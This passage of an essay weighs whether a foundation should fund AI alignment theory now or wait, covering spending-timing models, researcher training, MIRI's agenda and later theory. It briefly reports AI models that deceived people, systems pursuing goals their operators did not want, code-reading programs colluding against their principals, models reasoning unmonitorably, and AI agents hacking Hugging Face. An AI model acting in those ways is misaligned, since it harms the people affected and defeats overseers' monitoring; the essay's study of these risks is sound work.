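*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) replies more directly: "The problem is not access but understanding." It argues that researchers already had full access to frontier models that deceived people and pursued the wrong goals, and still struggled to fix them because they lacked a fundamental theory. A few months later, Leike reported simple and effective fixes, which weakens that argument for failures people can currently see. But he accepts that once people cannot understand what a model is doing, improving its score will mean optimising a test they do not fully trust. More access to frontier models would not show whether the test is sound.

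Even if alignment depends on frontier models, faster AI development doesn't necessarily help. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that when development goes twice as fast, each generation of models lasts half as long, so researchers have half as much time to learn from it and use it. If a generation lasts a year and an important experiment takes three months, researchers can run four experiments in sequence, each building on the last, before the next generation arrives. At double speed they can run only two, and extra agents cannot make up for the two lost experiments.

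Frontier dependence also affects when a funder should spend its money. If the most informative experiments need models that will not exist for ten years, a funder cannot pay for those experiments today. It can pay for tests, tools and trained people that will be ready when the models arrive, and for theory if that can progress without the models. The more strongly a funder believes that alignment progress depends on frontier models, the more of its experimental budget it should save until those models exist.

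## What late money can buy back

The third premise of the argument for starting early is that money a foundation saves now will not buy enough theoretical research when the need arises. Cook and Corlouer (2022) gave the clearest formal version of this premise in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They wanted to know how fast funders should spend before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

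In their model, one funder controls all the money for reducing risks from AGI. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on gaining influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. The stock of research, R, grows at the rate

$$R' = x^{\eta} R^{\alpha} + \lambda R$$

where x is the year's spending on research. For the other quantities, the paper gives a best guess and a range that it treats as 90 per cent likely to contain the true value.

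| Parameter | What it controls | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| η | How output responds to yearly spending | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| α | Whether a larger stock makes further research cheaper (above 0) or dearer (below 0) | 0 | −1.5 to 1 |
| λ | How fast existing research gains or loses value each year | −0.03 | −0.2 to −0.01 |

With the returns exponent η at 0.3, doubling a year's spending multiplies that year's output by only 1.23. The first fifth of the spending produces about 60 per cent of the output, presumably because funders pay for the best projects first. With α at −0.5, quadrupling the stock of research would halve what the next year's spending adds. In this equation, λ accounts for research going out of date, though economists use the same letter for the duplication exponent. With λ at −0.03, the existing stock loses half its value in about 23 years.

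Cook chose all of these values himself rather than deriving them from data, and said he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more".

### Ten years of research in two

If α and λ are both zero, the equation becomes $R' = x^{\eta}$, and the price of hurrying is easy to work out. Spending one unit of money a year for ten years produces ten units of research. To produce the same amount in two years, the funder needs a yearly rate y such that $2y^{\eta} = 10$, which gives

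$$y = 5^{1/\eta}$$

At η = 0.3, yearly spending has to be 214 times as high. Since it lasts two years instead of ten, the total cost is 43 times as high.

A funder who waits has more to spend because the savings grow. Suppose the foundation invests its yearly budget for eight years at 8.5 per cent, roughly the historical return on American shares, and then spends the savings along with its budgets for the last two years. It would have about 13 years' worth of budget to spend. The last column of the table shows how much research that money would buy in those two years, compared with ten years' worth from steady spending.

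| η | Yearly rate needed to match ten years in two | Total cost | Research bought by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 million times | 2 million times | 2.4 years' worth |
| 0.3 | 214 times | 43 times | 3.5 years' worth |
| 0.6 | 15 times | 2.9 times | 6.1 years' worth |
| 0.87 | 6.4 times | 1.3 times | 10 years' worth |
| 1 | 5 times | the same | 13 years' worth |

Waiting produces more research only if η is above roughly 0.87, well outside the range that Cook and Corlouer thought likely. Even if the savings grew by 20 per cent a year, η would have to be above 0.72. At η = 0.3, the savings would have to more than double every year for eight years. Some early shareholders in AI companies have had returns that high, but a foundation can't plan on them.

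More generally, finishing in 1/c of the time costs $c^{1/\eta - 1}$ times as much. The foundation with four years of warning would have to do its 12 years of theory in four, which at η = 0.3 costs 13 times as much. That is expensive, but a rich funder could pay it, and would have to only if theory turned out to be necessary.

A strict minimum duration is different because no amount of money can shorten it. A theory might have both a short minimum and steep diminishing returns. Suppose that two of the 12 years cannot be shortened and the other ten follow the formula. The foundation then has two years for ten years' work, which costs 43 times as much. If three years cannot be shortened, it has one year for nine years' work, at about 170 times the cost. If four cannot, no sum is enough. So the case for an early start doesn't require a minimum longer than the warning, since a somewhat shorter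 one can make the work unaffordable.

Cook and Corlouer use a negative α to represent serial research, but α has no effect on these prices. If λ is zero and α is below 1, the equation can be rearranged and integrated to give

$$\frac{R^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} = \text{constant} + \int x^{\eta}\,dt$$

The final stock of research depends only on the sum of $x^{\eta}$ over the years, so two years at 214 times the ordinary rate still match ten ordinary years, whatever α is. By "highly serial" they mean a field in which progress depends on a few problems that only a few people can solve, which makes each advance more expensive. Their model has no chain of steps that must take some minimum time.

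### How fast the model's funder should spend

In 2022 Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders concerned about AI risk were spending at most 3 per cent of their capital on it each year. They concluded that the best rate was at least 5 per cent and in some cases 35 per cent. The table shows the best rate averaged over the years to 2030, with a range where the paper gives more than one figure.

| Even chance of AGI by | Easy | Medium | Hard |
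|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

"Hard" here means that AGI would have had only a 4 per cent chance of going well if it had arrived immediately, and that more research and influence would improve the odds slowly. The chance was 10 per cent in the medium case and 25 per cent in the easy one. "Hard" does not mean that new theory is needed.

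In the model, a harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI comes soon but slower spending if it comes late. The late result is the opposite of what someone worried about serial time would expect. It arises because the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. When the problem is hard, the funder starts on the flat part at the bottom, where extra research barely helps, and may do better by letting the money grow until it can pay for enough research to reach the steep part. In the hard case with AGI around 2050, the best schedule improves on spending a steady 4 per cent a year by only 1.55 per cent, compared with 39 per cent in the medium case with AGI around 2030. Timing therefore matters least in the case that looks most like a long, deep research programme. But the model sets no minimum duration for the research, so it cannot show what a funder should do if there is one.

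Both highly serial research (α = −0.5) and highly parallel research (α = 0.5) call for faster early spending than α = 0. Cook and Corlouer found the serial result more surprising and left it for later work.

They also added a "fire alarm", a period in which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive and can spend part of the savings on last-minute work. Spending a tenth of the money over six months raised the funder's overall score, which is roughly the chance of success, by 36 per cent. Spending a fifth over a year raised it by 56 per cent. Unexpectedly, the prospect of an alarm also made it better, in this model, to spend faster beforehand.

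They guessed that an alarm would last about six months, far less than the foundation's four years. They set η at 0.05 for that period, so doubling spending would add only about 3.5 per cent to research output. They expected panic, and thought the most useful work might need access to systems that AI companies were keeping secret. But people would by then know what AGI looked like, and some would work harder.

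A month after publication, Cook added a simulation that treated nearly all the parameters as uncertain. The best constant rate was 4 to 6 per cent a year. With one change of rate allowed, it was about 8 per cent until 2030 and 6 per cent afterwards. He warned that the simulation used few samples.

### Problems with the model

Trammell, who had worked on similar models, thought this one was roughly on the right track for someone controlling the whole AI safety budget. A funder who controls only part of it has to consider how others will respond, which makes it a game theory problem. Cook accepted the point, but guessed that people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe have similar enough goals to be treated as one actor.

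Trammell also found an error that he thought made the numerical results unreliable. The value of spending after the alarm, relative to spending before it, depends on the units in which money is measured. At $100 million a year, the formula with η = 0.05 gives 1 per cent as much research as the formula with η = 0.3 if x is in dollars, 32 per cent if x is in millions, and 178 per cent if x is in billions. In the last case, the alarm makes money more productive instead of less. Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, and that a later version would keep η the same and multiply the output by a constant instead. The error therefore doesn't affect the table of spending rates, but it does affect the gains of 36 and 56 per cent.

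Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was its treatment of outside research. If universities and companies do a lot of alignment research anyway, the funder's schedule hardly matters. Readers also doubted that anyone could spend a third of the money in a year without waste or giving the field a bad reputation.

The paper's inputs are now out of date. In October 2022 the forecasting site Metaculus put the median date for AGI at 2040. In January 2026, in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd used about 2033 as a central estimate. He helps run MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. The paper's estimate of $4 billion for AI risk came from a total of $32.3 billion in the effective altruism movement. Of that total, $17 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed the month after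 the paper appeared. A funder who saves for eight years also risks losing the money before it can be spent.

The guess that late money buys almost no research may also be out of date. Cook and Corlouer noted that anyone who expected very capable AI tools before AGI could assume much higher returns during the alarm. After the automated studies of 2026, that assumption is reasonable for experiments with a clear score, but nobody has evidence to justify it for the search for definitions.

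### When everyone else has more money later

Funders may soon have far more money than in 2022. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the November IPO price. Much of this may go to causes such as global health. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their own shares until spring.

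The returns exponent suggests that a foundation should not leave alignment theory to these richer donors. If total yearly spending on alignment research rises tenfold and η = 0.3, an extra dollar will add only a fifth as much research as it does now, because the new donors will already have paid for the best projects. Eight years' growth at 8.5 per cent nearly doubles the foundation's dollar, but it still buys less than two-fifths as much research as a dollar spent now. This is Trammell's case of a funder who controls only part of the budget, and here it strengthens the argument for spending early. This assumes that the pool of good projects stays the same size. If early grants or better AI tools create new projects, late money will be worth more.

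*We need unhobbled donors* (2026), an essay by someone who works on field-building, also recommends giving early, because large new donors will at first choose from existing organisations. Whoever pays to start an organisation now therefore helps decide what those donors can fund. The essay adds that good projects often wait three to six months for a funding decision. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, told AsiaOne that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide work on AI safety grants, and together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. One funder, Longview Philanthropy, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and much faster growth might lower the quality of decisions.

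*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* proposes a way to spend large sums quickly. A funder would first give a team about $5 million for a year, including $3 million for computing. If the team could show on a graph that safety improved as it spent more, the funder would follow with $14 million and then, perhaps within months, $108 million. In effect, each larger payment would depend on evidence that η is close to 1 for that kind of work. Funding of this kind could make it much less harmful to postpone experiments. But the team needs a quantity to plot, such as the number of serious faults its agents find in a model, and the search for definitions doesn't yet have one.

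### The time it takes to train people

People still have to judge the conceptual work that machines do, and those people take years to train. In *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, Kidd (2023) worried that there might not be enough serial time left for the existing teams. He wanted the field to pursue more research directions at once, preferably ones that would not all fail for the same reason. He thought the obstacle was a shortage of "research leads", people who can choose a problem, explain why solving it would help, and change course when AI changes.

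Kidd thought that engineers and other contributors were relatively easy to train or hire. He called them a serial bottleneck, because more of them speed up an existing research direction, and called research leads a parallel bottleneck, because each new lead can open another direction. As evidence, he pointed out that MIRI had frozen hiring for a long time but took on five people as soon as one particular researcher joined. He also thought that Redwood Research, another alignment organisation, had shrunk partly because it could not find or train enough research managers. These are anecdotes from someone whose organisation trains researchers, but employers gave similar accounts in later interviews.

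MATS carried out 23 such interviews in the last quarter of 2025, with hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees described a shortage of senior people who could supervise newcomers. Even where funding exists, each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so organisations reject promising candidates who would need a lot of supervision. Some employers said that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close guidance.

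There is no shortage of newcomers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026, although many of the programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. MATS alone has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021, with more than 100 mentors. About 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and about 10 per cent have helped found an organisation or research team. The 10 per cent figure is probably the better guide to how many become leads.

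The main MATS fellowship lasts ten weeks and now runs three times a year instead of two (MATS 2026). MATS's *Winter 2024* reports that fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and that about 80 per cent of applicants in recent cohorts got one. Someone who does both gets at most about 15 months of training. Kidd has written that researchers take a long time to train, that many drop out, and that trainees often need to work as apprentices because mentors cannot write down much of what they know.

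The number of available mentors can limit what late money buys. Suppose ten people can lead theoretical research, each can train two others at a time, training takes three years, and every trainee then becomes a lead. The number of leads would triple every three years. A foundation that starts today would have 2,430 leads after 15 years, while one that waits for a warning and has four years left would have 30 for the final year. If only one trainee in four becomes a lead, the totals are 76 and 15. Higher salaries might attract better trainees, but the totals would change only if training became faster or more successful, or if each mentor took on more people.

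Training time matters even if the research can be divided among any number of people. If newcomers need three years before they are useful, a four-year warning leaves them one year to work. So even a funder who doubts that theoretical work must take a long time has a reason to train theorists early.

There are some ways round this. Established researchers can move in from neighbouring fields, as newcomers did after eminent life scientists died, and a mathematician of 45 needs less training than a student. *Are short AI timelines really higher-leverage?* points out that people trained on other alignment problems can also switch, but adds that not all work for longer timelines can be "costlessly deferred". A new copy of an AI researcher needs no training at all. Kidd himself suggested in the interview that AI labour might compress decades of alignment work into a short period, and said that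 the more people understand beforehand, the easier it will be to hand the work over.

But AI may also increase the demand for experienced people. The employers MATS interviewed said that senior engineers get much more from AI tools than junior ones, who often accept badly designed code. They expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations expected people who can create new research directions to become more valuable within two years. If fewer juniors find jobs, fewer will gain the experience to become senior, and a late funder may find even fewer experts to hire.

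### Choosing what an AI should aim at

Some alignment researchers argue that one theoretical question in particular cannot wait for better helpers: what goal people should give an AI that acts on its own and is too powerful to correct. Yudkowsky's well-known proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", is that the AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. In one version, delegates representing each person negotiate in an imaginary parliament. For years nobody noticed that the negotiating rules give extra power to anyone who wants to hurt other people for its own sake. Yudkowsky's description of the proposal has included a warning about this since 2023.

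Ideas from politics can go wrong in the same way. The Condorcet criterion, a standard test of voting systems, requires that an option win if it would beat every other option in a two-way vote. Suppose 51 people out of 100 agree about everything and very slightly prefer that the other 49 suffer as much as possible. That option wins every vote by 51 to 49, however terrible it is for the minority. In an ordinary democracy, the majority would face resistance and losses if it tried this, but a sufficiently powerful AI that followed the rule would do it anyway.

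People who want to postpone the question usually argue that we can first build AI systems that follow instructions, then use them to gain time or think faster. The researchers who want to start now are doubtful about both steps.

Suppose a group of governments uses such a system to stop all rival AI projects. The group then has as much calendar time as it wants, but its members may not be willing to wait. One government may face an election, another may want to settle the matter before its leader's term ends, and all may fear that the coalition will break up. They could reasonably decide to take a risk on the best goal proposed so far. If earlier work had exposed a disastrous flaw in that goal, some of them might hesitate.

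AI assistants might provide thinking time instead, but people can know how to make an AI pursue a given goal without being good at judging the goal. A very helpful assistant also needs some idea of what "we" want. People disagree about that and about how to settle those disagreements, so whoever builds the assistant has to answer part of the question before it can help with the rest. An assistant too weak to raise this problem may also be too weak to save much time. The same researchers accept that a carefully designed assistant could speed up the work somewhat.

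The weakest part of this argument is its evidence that the work takes a long time. The flaw in the parliament went unnoticed for years, but hardly anyone was looking for such flaws, and as far as the argument's proponents could tell, nobody was working on the question full-time. The delay came from neglect rather than from steps that had to be done in order. Some of the work may still be serial, since researchers have to propose and criticise goals in rounds, as they do with definitions of corrigibility, but nobody knows how many rounds they need.

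Early work could be useful even if it doesn't find a good goal for a powerful AI. Finding one may be extremely hard, but showing that a particular goal is bad is much easier, and a few people could start looking for flaws in the existing proposals now. If nobody ever builds such an AI, the money will have bought little, but a few salaries are a small part of a foundation's budget.

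## The case for waiting: early theory may address the wrong problem

The extra years from an early start are worth little if researchers spend them on the wrong problem. This possibility casts doubt on the fifth premise, that theory done now will still be relevant when somebody builds the systems that need it. Ord described this risk in 2014, in the same essay where he gave serial depth as a reason to start early.

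### Why Ord preferred to wait

Ord imagined someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. AI might turn out not to be the greatest danger, or self-improvement might not be what makes it dangerous. Mainstream AI researchers might have done the work anyway, or later tools might make it far easier. The researcher wouldn't be to blame for failing to foresee this, but she could have avoided the bad luck by waiting until the danger was close enough to see clearly. Because distant dangers are hard to see clearly, Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

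A few moderate doubts are enough to produce a figure as low as a tenth. Suppose a project has a 55 per cent chance of addressing the right risk, and the same chance of taking a useful approach, of not duplicating other people's work and of not being overtaken by better tools. If these chances are independent, the project has about a 9 per cent chance of meeting all four conditions.

Ord counted serial depth as a reason to start early. He accepted that nobody should save all their research labour for the final year, because many people working at the last minute would get diminishing returns. But he was less certain of this factor than of any other in the essay. The examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, and he could not say how the benefit compared with the risk of working on the wrong problem. If alignment theory needs a head start of only two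 years, the foundation can wait for its four-year warning.

In the meantime, he recommended work that sets the direction of later efforts, builds lasting skills or brings in more people and money. He thought an hour spent recruiting early on might produce a hundred hours of labour later. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem for skills, money and people, because they can move to whichever problem turns out to matter. He found it plausible that this kind of work was worth ten times as much as ordinary labour. He thought early research on a specific risk was justified mainly by its side effects, such as showing whether the risk was credible or winning the attention of academics.

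Ord was comparing every risk to humanity's survival, at a time when surveys put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. The foundation has already chosen AI and is planning on a 15-year horizon, so some of his doubts apply to it less. Removing only the doubt about whether one has chosen the right risk raises the figure from 9 to 17 per cent.

### Research as a way to recruit

One of the essay's first readers replied that a movement needs something to form around. The reader argued that interesting research attracts other researchers, and that a group that only talks about doing research will draw people who like to talk about it. The reader added that trying to solve a problem teaches things that planning cannot, and that a movement may break up or lose interest before the ideal moment arrives.

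Ord had already allowed for some of this, but the reply weakens his contrast between research and growth. Kidd's trainees often have to learn as apprentices, which requires a mentor with an active project. A foundation that wants more theorists in ten years may therefore have to fund some theory now, even if it expects not to use the results.

Another reader thought that 25 to 35 years was not very long, and that people who start early do a larger share of the total work. But that larger share doesn't necessarily add much to what the field achieves, because early researchers solve the easiest problems first and leave the harder ones to others.

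In January 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum featured the essay again and asked whether the past decade should have had more community growth and less research. One reader leaned towards yes, because the movement was still short of the talent and power needed for big problems. The few replies are weak evidence, but by then people could examine the early research's record.

### What MIRI set out to solve

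MIRI began its main theoretical programme at about the time Ord was writing. *Our new technical research agenda overview* introduced it in December 2014, along with six supporting papers. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) tried to reduce the risk of irrelevance by choosing problems that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would face. They also wanted problems that researchers could start on at once, that few others were studying, and that would be unsafe to hand over to an AI.

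| Topic | Question |
|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How should a system learn about a world that contains the system itself? |
| Decision theory | How should it work out what would happen if it took an action it will not in fact take? |
| Logical uncertainty | How confident should it be in a mathematical claim that it has not yet proved or disproved? |
| Vingean reflection | How can it reason about a successor more intelligent than itself? |
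| Corrigibility | How can it allow for dangerous flaws in its own design? |
| Value learning | How can it learn what its operators want? |

Soares and Fallenstein illustrated the aim of their agenda with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can search the full tree, but the description gave programmers an ideal to approximate with shortcuts. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of intelligence in general.

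### The result on logical uncertainty

The best-known success is logical induction, from 2016. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, but a real reasoner may know exactly how a complicated machine works and still not know where a ball dropped into it will come out.

Researchers had earlier looked for a way to assign sensible starting probabilities to all mathematical sentences. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a desirable way to do this in 2013, but the same year Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no computer could approximate it. Soares and Fallenstein also found two other proposals unsatisfactory.

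Logical induction replaced this search with a market. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains that it treats each sentence as a share whose price is the reasoner's confidence in it. The prices change daily as a slow process proves more theorems. The defining requirement is that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profit while risking a limited amount.

Suppose each sentence states that a particular distant digit of π is a seven, each share pays a dollar if its sentence is true, and the price stays at 30 cents. About one share in ten will pay, so a trader who keeps selling them makes 20 cents a share on average, and the total profit grows without limit. The requirement rules this out, so unless some fast program can predict the digits, the price has to settle near 10 cents long before anyone computes them.

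The oldest failed proposal the agenda cites for this problem is from 2012, so the series of attempts took about four years. That is longer than the periods in Ord's business examples, but no longer than the period in the foundation's warning.

### Which results people still use

A second result from the period concerns cooperation between programs that can read each other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots seem stuck, because each must first prove that the other will cooperate.

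A theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 solves this problem. Löb showed that if a formal system can prove the statement "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X. Let X be the claim that both FairBots cooperate. If a proof of X exists, each program will eventually find it and cooperate, which makes X true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove X, and the two programs cooperate.

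Six researchers, including Christiano, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky, circulated this result in 2014. Their FairBot searched proofs of any length, which no real program can do, so Andrew Critch later devised a version that limits the length of the proofs. In 2022 Critch and two colleagues published a list of open problems. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) settles several of them, refutes one of the 2022 examples, and checks every result in Lean.

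Work on the agenda's question about world-models continues too. Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor, from 1964, uses every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. But the predictor is not itself computable, so it cannot properly model a world that contains predictors like it. In 2015 MIRI researchers and a collaborator proposed a way around this using an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. It answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle, and answers at random when a definite answer would contradict itself.

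Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves that a predictor with such an oracle can learn part of a pattern. In one example, every second digit of a sequence repeats the digit before it, and the other digits need not follow any computable rule. Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn even this. Kusum compares the new predictor with a rival that applies the rule where it can and copies the predictor everywhere else. The rival's total advantage, measured by the logarithm of the probabilities the two assign, is at most

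$$(K + C)\ln 2$$

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies the rival and C is a constant. The limit does not grow with the sequence, so the predictor eventually learns the rule.

Kusum did this work on a fellowship, with two mentors from the field, and used a construction one of them had published with colleagues. The steps depend on one another, but a newcomer could take the latest one in a short project. The problem therefore seems to have been neglected for much of the eleven years between 2015 and 2026. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a similar construction in a theory of how several learning agents interact.

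So the mathematics has lasted better than Ord's tenth might suggest. But most of the people building on it are theorists, and they can cite a theorem for years without making any AI system safer. A language model does not choose its actions by searching for proofs, and nobody can work out its reasons from its billions of parameters the way one FairBot can read another's code. Levine calls the FairBot result a proof of concept and points out that programs that can read one another's code could also collude against the people they work for.

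### What language models overturned

The agenda's account of value learning is more outdated than its logic. Soares and Fallenstein imagined operators training a system by labelling scenes of happy people as good and scenes of suffering as bad. The system might conclude that people value anything human-shaped that looks happy, and build happy-looking puppets. Today's language models learn a great deal about what people care about from ordinary text, which makes that particular mistake much less likely.

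But the agenda also said that it would not be enough for a system to understand people's wishes. People know that sex evolved for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. A system could similarly understand what its operators want and pursue something else, and this is still a problem with language models.

The assumption that programmers will choose an AI system's utility function has weakened. According to Levine, a system trained to maximise a reward often does not pursue that reward once deployed, and researchers still lack a theory that predicts its goals from its training.

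The largest surprise may be that many AI systems now reason in readable text before they act, a possibility the agenda did not discuss. Levine says current safety practice depends on people monitoring that text. Investigators relied on such transcripts when AI agents hacked the website Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody in 2014 could have been expected to plan for readable reasoning, but a funder who had waited would have known about it.

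However, research that starts later can still be nearsighted. Levine also reports that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, so research designed around readable reasoning may go out of date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord noted that nine years earlier there were no large language models and no transformers, the design they use. He advised people preparing for a later arrival of transformative AI to be less keen on approaches tailored to today's world. By that standard, a theorem about agents in general is a better way to prepare for 2035 than a tool for inspecting this year's models.

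An early reader of *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that useful safety theory could come before advanced AI and expected the two to develop together. The reader had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. The prediction held up well for value learning but poorly for logical induction, which needed no prototype.

### Why MIRI changed course

Only 19 months into the programme, in July 2016, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced that its researchers would spend about half their time on a second agenda about machine-learning systems. MIRI (2024) later described a longer series of changes.

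| Period | Main aim |
|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible |
| About 2003 to 2006 | Work on the alignment problem |
| About 2006 to 2012 | Build communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning |
| 2013 to 2016 | Agent foundations, and help for the young alignment field |
| 2017 to 2020 | New alignment research with much more engineering |
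| 2021 to 2022 | Look for more promising plans |
| From 2023 | Policy and public communication |

MIRI's earliest aim is an extreme case of poor foresight. Its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, so they spent their first years trying to speed up the development of superintelligent AI, which is now what they most want to prevent.

Soares said that the research MIRI started in 2017 had "largely failed" by the end of 2020. He was referring to the engineering-heavy programme, not the theory of 2014, so moving closer to practical systems was not enough to make the later work succeed.

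In January 2024 MIRI said it thought the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than expected and made it seem more plausible that people could build dangerous AI with few or no new ideas. In a poll of most of its researchers the previous autumn, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. MIRI would keep funding some research, but its priority would be an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The agent foundations team left that June. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown more pessimistic about such work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes".

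These reasons are about time. Soares and Yudkowsky had come to believe that S was longer than D, so MIRI made gaining time its priority. Nobody at MIRI claimed that the theory had turned out to be irrelevant. One reader objected that a pause is useful only if somebody uses it, and asked why MIRI would drop research it thought the world needed. A MIRI staff member replied that the leaders had too little hope in this line of research to keep supporting it, although he thought it was good on balance that the research existed.

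A commenter on the January announcement read the same record more hopefully. The commenter guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original lines of attack on alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and thought a solution within ten years was possible. If so few people have tried, the slow progress may be due to neglect. The shared assumptions also suggest a drawback of starting early that Ord did not list. Researchers in a small field may train newcomers in one mistaken set of concepts, and then interpret their lack of progress as proof that the problem is too hard.

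### Theory that should outlast a change of machine

Some researchers now try to avoid working on the wrong problem by proving results about learning or agency in general. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is the most direct successor to MIRI's. Kosoy writes in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* that the aim is to prove that alignment methods work under clearly stated assumptions. One strand concerns how agents can learn about a world that contains other agents when none of them can have a complete model of the others. Another is an attempt to explain why deep learning generalises as well as it does, so the agenda is less detached from modern AI than MIRI's was.

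Kosoy announced two new papers in 2025, in April and June. Much of this progress comes from the years Kosoy and Alex Appel have spent developing the ideas together. But newcomers have also contributed, and ALTER (2024), an Israeli organisation that supported the work, credits MATS scholars with recent results. The team seems to be limited more by money than by serial research time. It spent about $400,000 in a year and raised nothing when it sought funds for a third researcher on the website Manifund.

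Singular learning theory has a different history. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed it to explain models in which many settings of the parameters produce the same behaviour, and people working on AI safety took it up later. Standard theory charges a model for every parameter it has. With d parameters and n examples, the penalty for complexity is

$$\frac{d}{2}\log n$$

Watanabe proved that in singular models d/2 is replaced by a learning coefficient λ, which is often smaller. It measures how plentiful the good settings are. Levine gives the example of two parameters a and b, each between −1 and 1, with an error of a²b². The error is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the perfect settings form a cross. About 5.6 per cent of all settings have an error below 0.0001. If the error were a² + b², with a single perfect setting in the middle, the share would be about 0.008 per cent,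 roughly 700 times smaller.

Alignment researchers want to know which of many equally good solutions training will find, because two models that behave alike in tests may behave differently afterwards. Watanabe's theorem is about ideal Bayesian learning, and whether it also predicts what ordinary training selects remains a central open question. The alignment field got this long chain of mathematics without funding it. A funder in 2014 would have had little reason to pay for it, and the field would have lost nothing by waiting. This case supports Ord's worry about work that others would have done anyway.

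A third line of work comes from Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who ask what any competent agent must contain. They proved that if an agent makes nearly the best decisions across a wide enough range of changes to its environment, an observer can work out an approximate causal model of that environment from the agent's goal and choices alone. In a follow-up with David Abel, they proved a similar result for agents that can pursue long chains of sub-goals. For chains of $n$ sub-goals, the error in the recovered model shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so making the chain four times as long halves the error. The theorems do not assume a utility function written by programmers or any particular type of neural network. They draw more on existing mathematics of cause and effect than on MIRI's agenda, and were proved by people outside MIRI.

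None of these programmes has yet given developers a proof that a particular AI system is safe, but they do show that researchers can choose questions that stay relevant when the technology changes, as the fifth premise requires. They are weaker evidence that such research must take a long time, because so much of the progress came from newcomers and ideas from other fields.

### When early work beats late work

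The choice between starting now and waiting depends on how much value misdirection destroys and how much the extra years are worth. Let F(t) again be the chance that researchers finish a theory within t years. Let ρ be the chance that theory begun today addresses the right problem, as a fraction of the same chance for theory begun at the warning. Ord's figure corresponds to a ρ below 0.1. If the two programmes cost the same and neither changes direction, the early one is more likely to succeed when

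$$\rho > \frac{F(W)}{F(D)}$$

The table applies this to the foundation, with its 15 years and its 4 years of warning. Each theory needs a minimum time plus a random time that follows an exponential distribution.

| Minimum time | Average random time | Finished in 15 years | Finished in 4 years | Early start is better if ρ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years | 99.9% | 78% | 0.78 |
| 3 years | 5 years | 91% | 18% | 0.20 |
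| 10 years | 20 years | 22% | 0% | 0 |

When ρ is 0.1, waiting is better for the two shorter theories. Without Ord's doubt about the right risk, ρ is 0.17, and waiting is still slightly better for the middle theory. For the longest theory, starting early is better whenever ρ is above zero, but when ρ is 0.1 it has at most about a 2 per cent chance of success.

This is too harsh on early work in one respect, because researchers can change direction. MIRI moved half its effort after 19 months. If the foundation's theorists spend five years on the wrong problem and then notice, they have ten years left, compared with four for a team that starts at the warning. They will have more time than that team as long as they notice before the warning comes. They will still have lost the money spent on those five years, and perhaps some of their ability to see the problem afresh.

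The condition is therefore easiest to meet for theory that cannot be finished quickly, assumes little about how people will build AI, and can be checked regularly for mistakes. Precise definitions of corrigibility may qualify, since a computer can now search overnight for their absurd consequences. A detailed plan for controlling one imagined design of superintelligence probably does not qualify.

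## Whether a small chance of a hard world is enough

Funding a theory that is slow to build and likely to stay relevant can still be a poor use of money for a foundation that expects experiments to suffice. The foundation also has to ask how likely its money is to change the outcome. That depends on how likely it thinks a hard world is, whether the theory would take an amount of time for which an early start matters, whether the foundation funds the right direction, and whether AI developers use the result.

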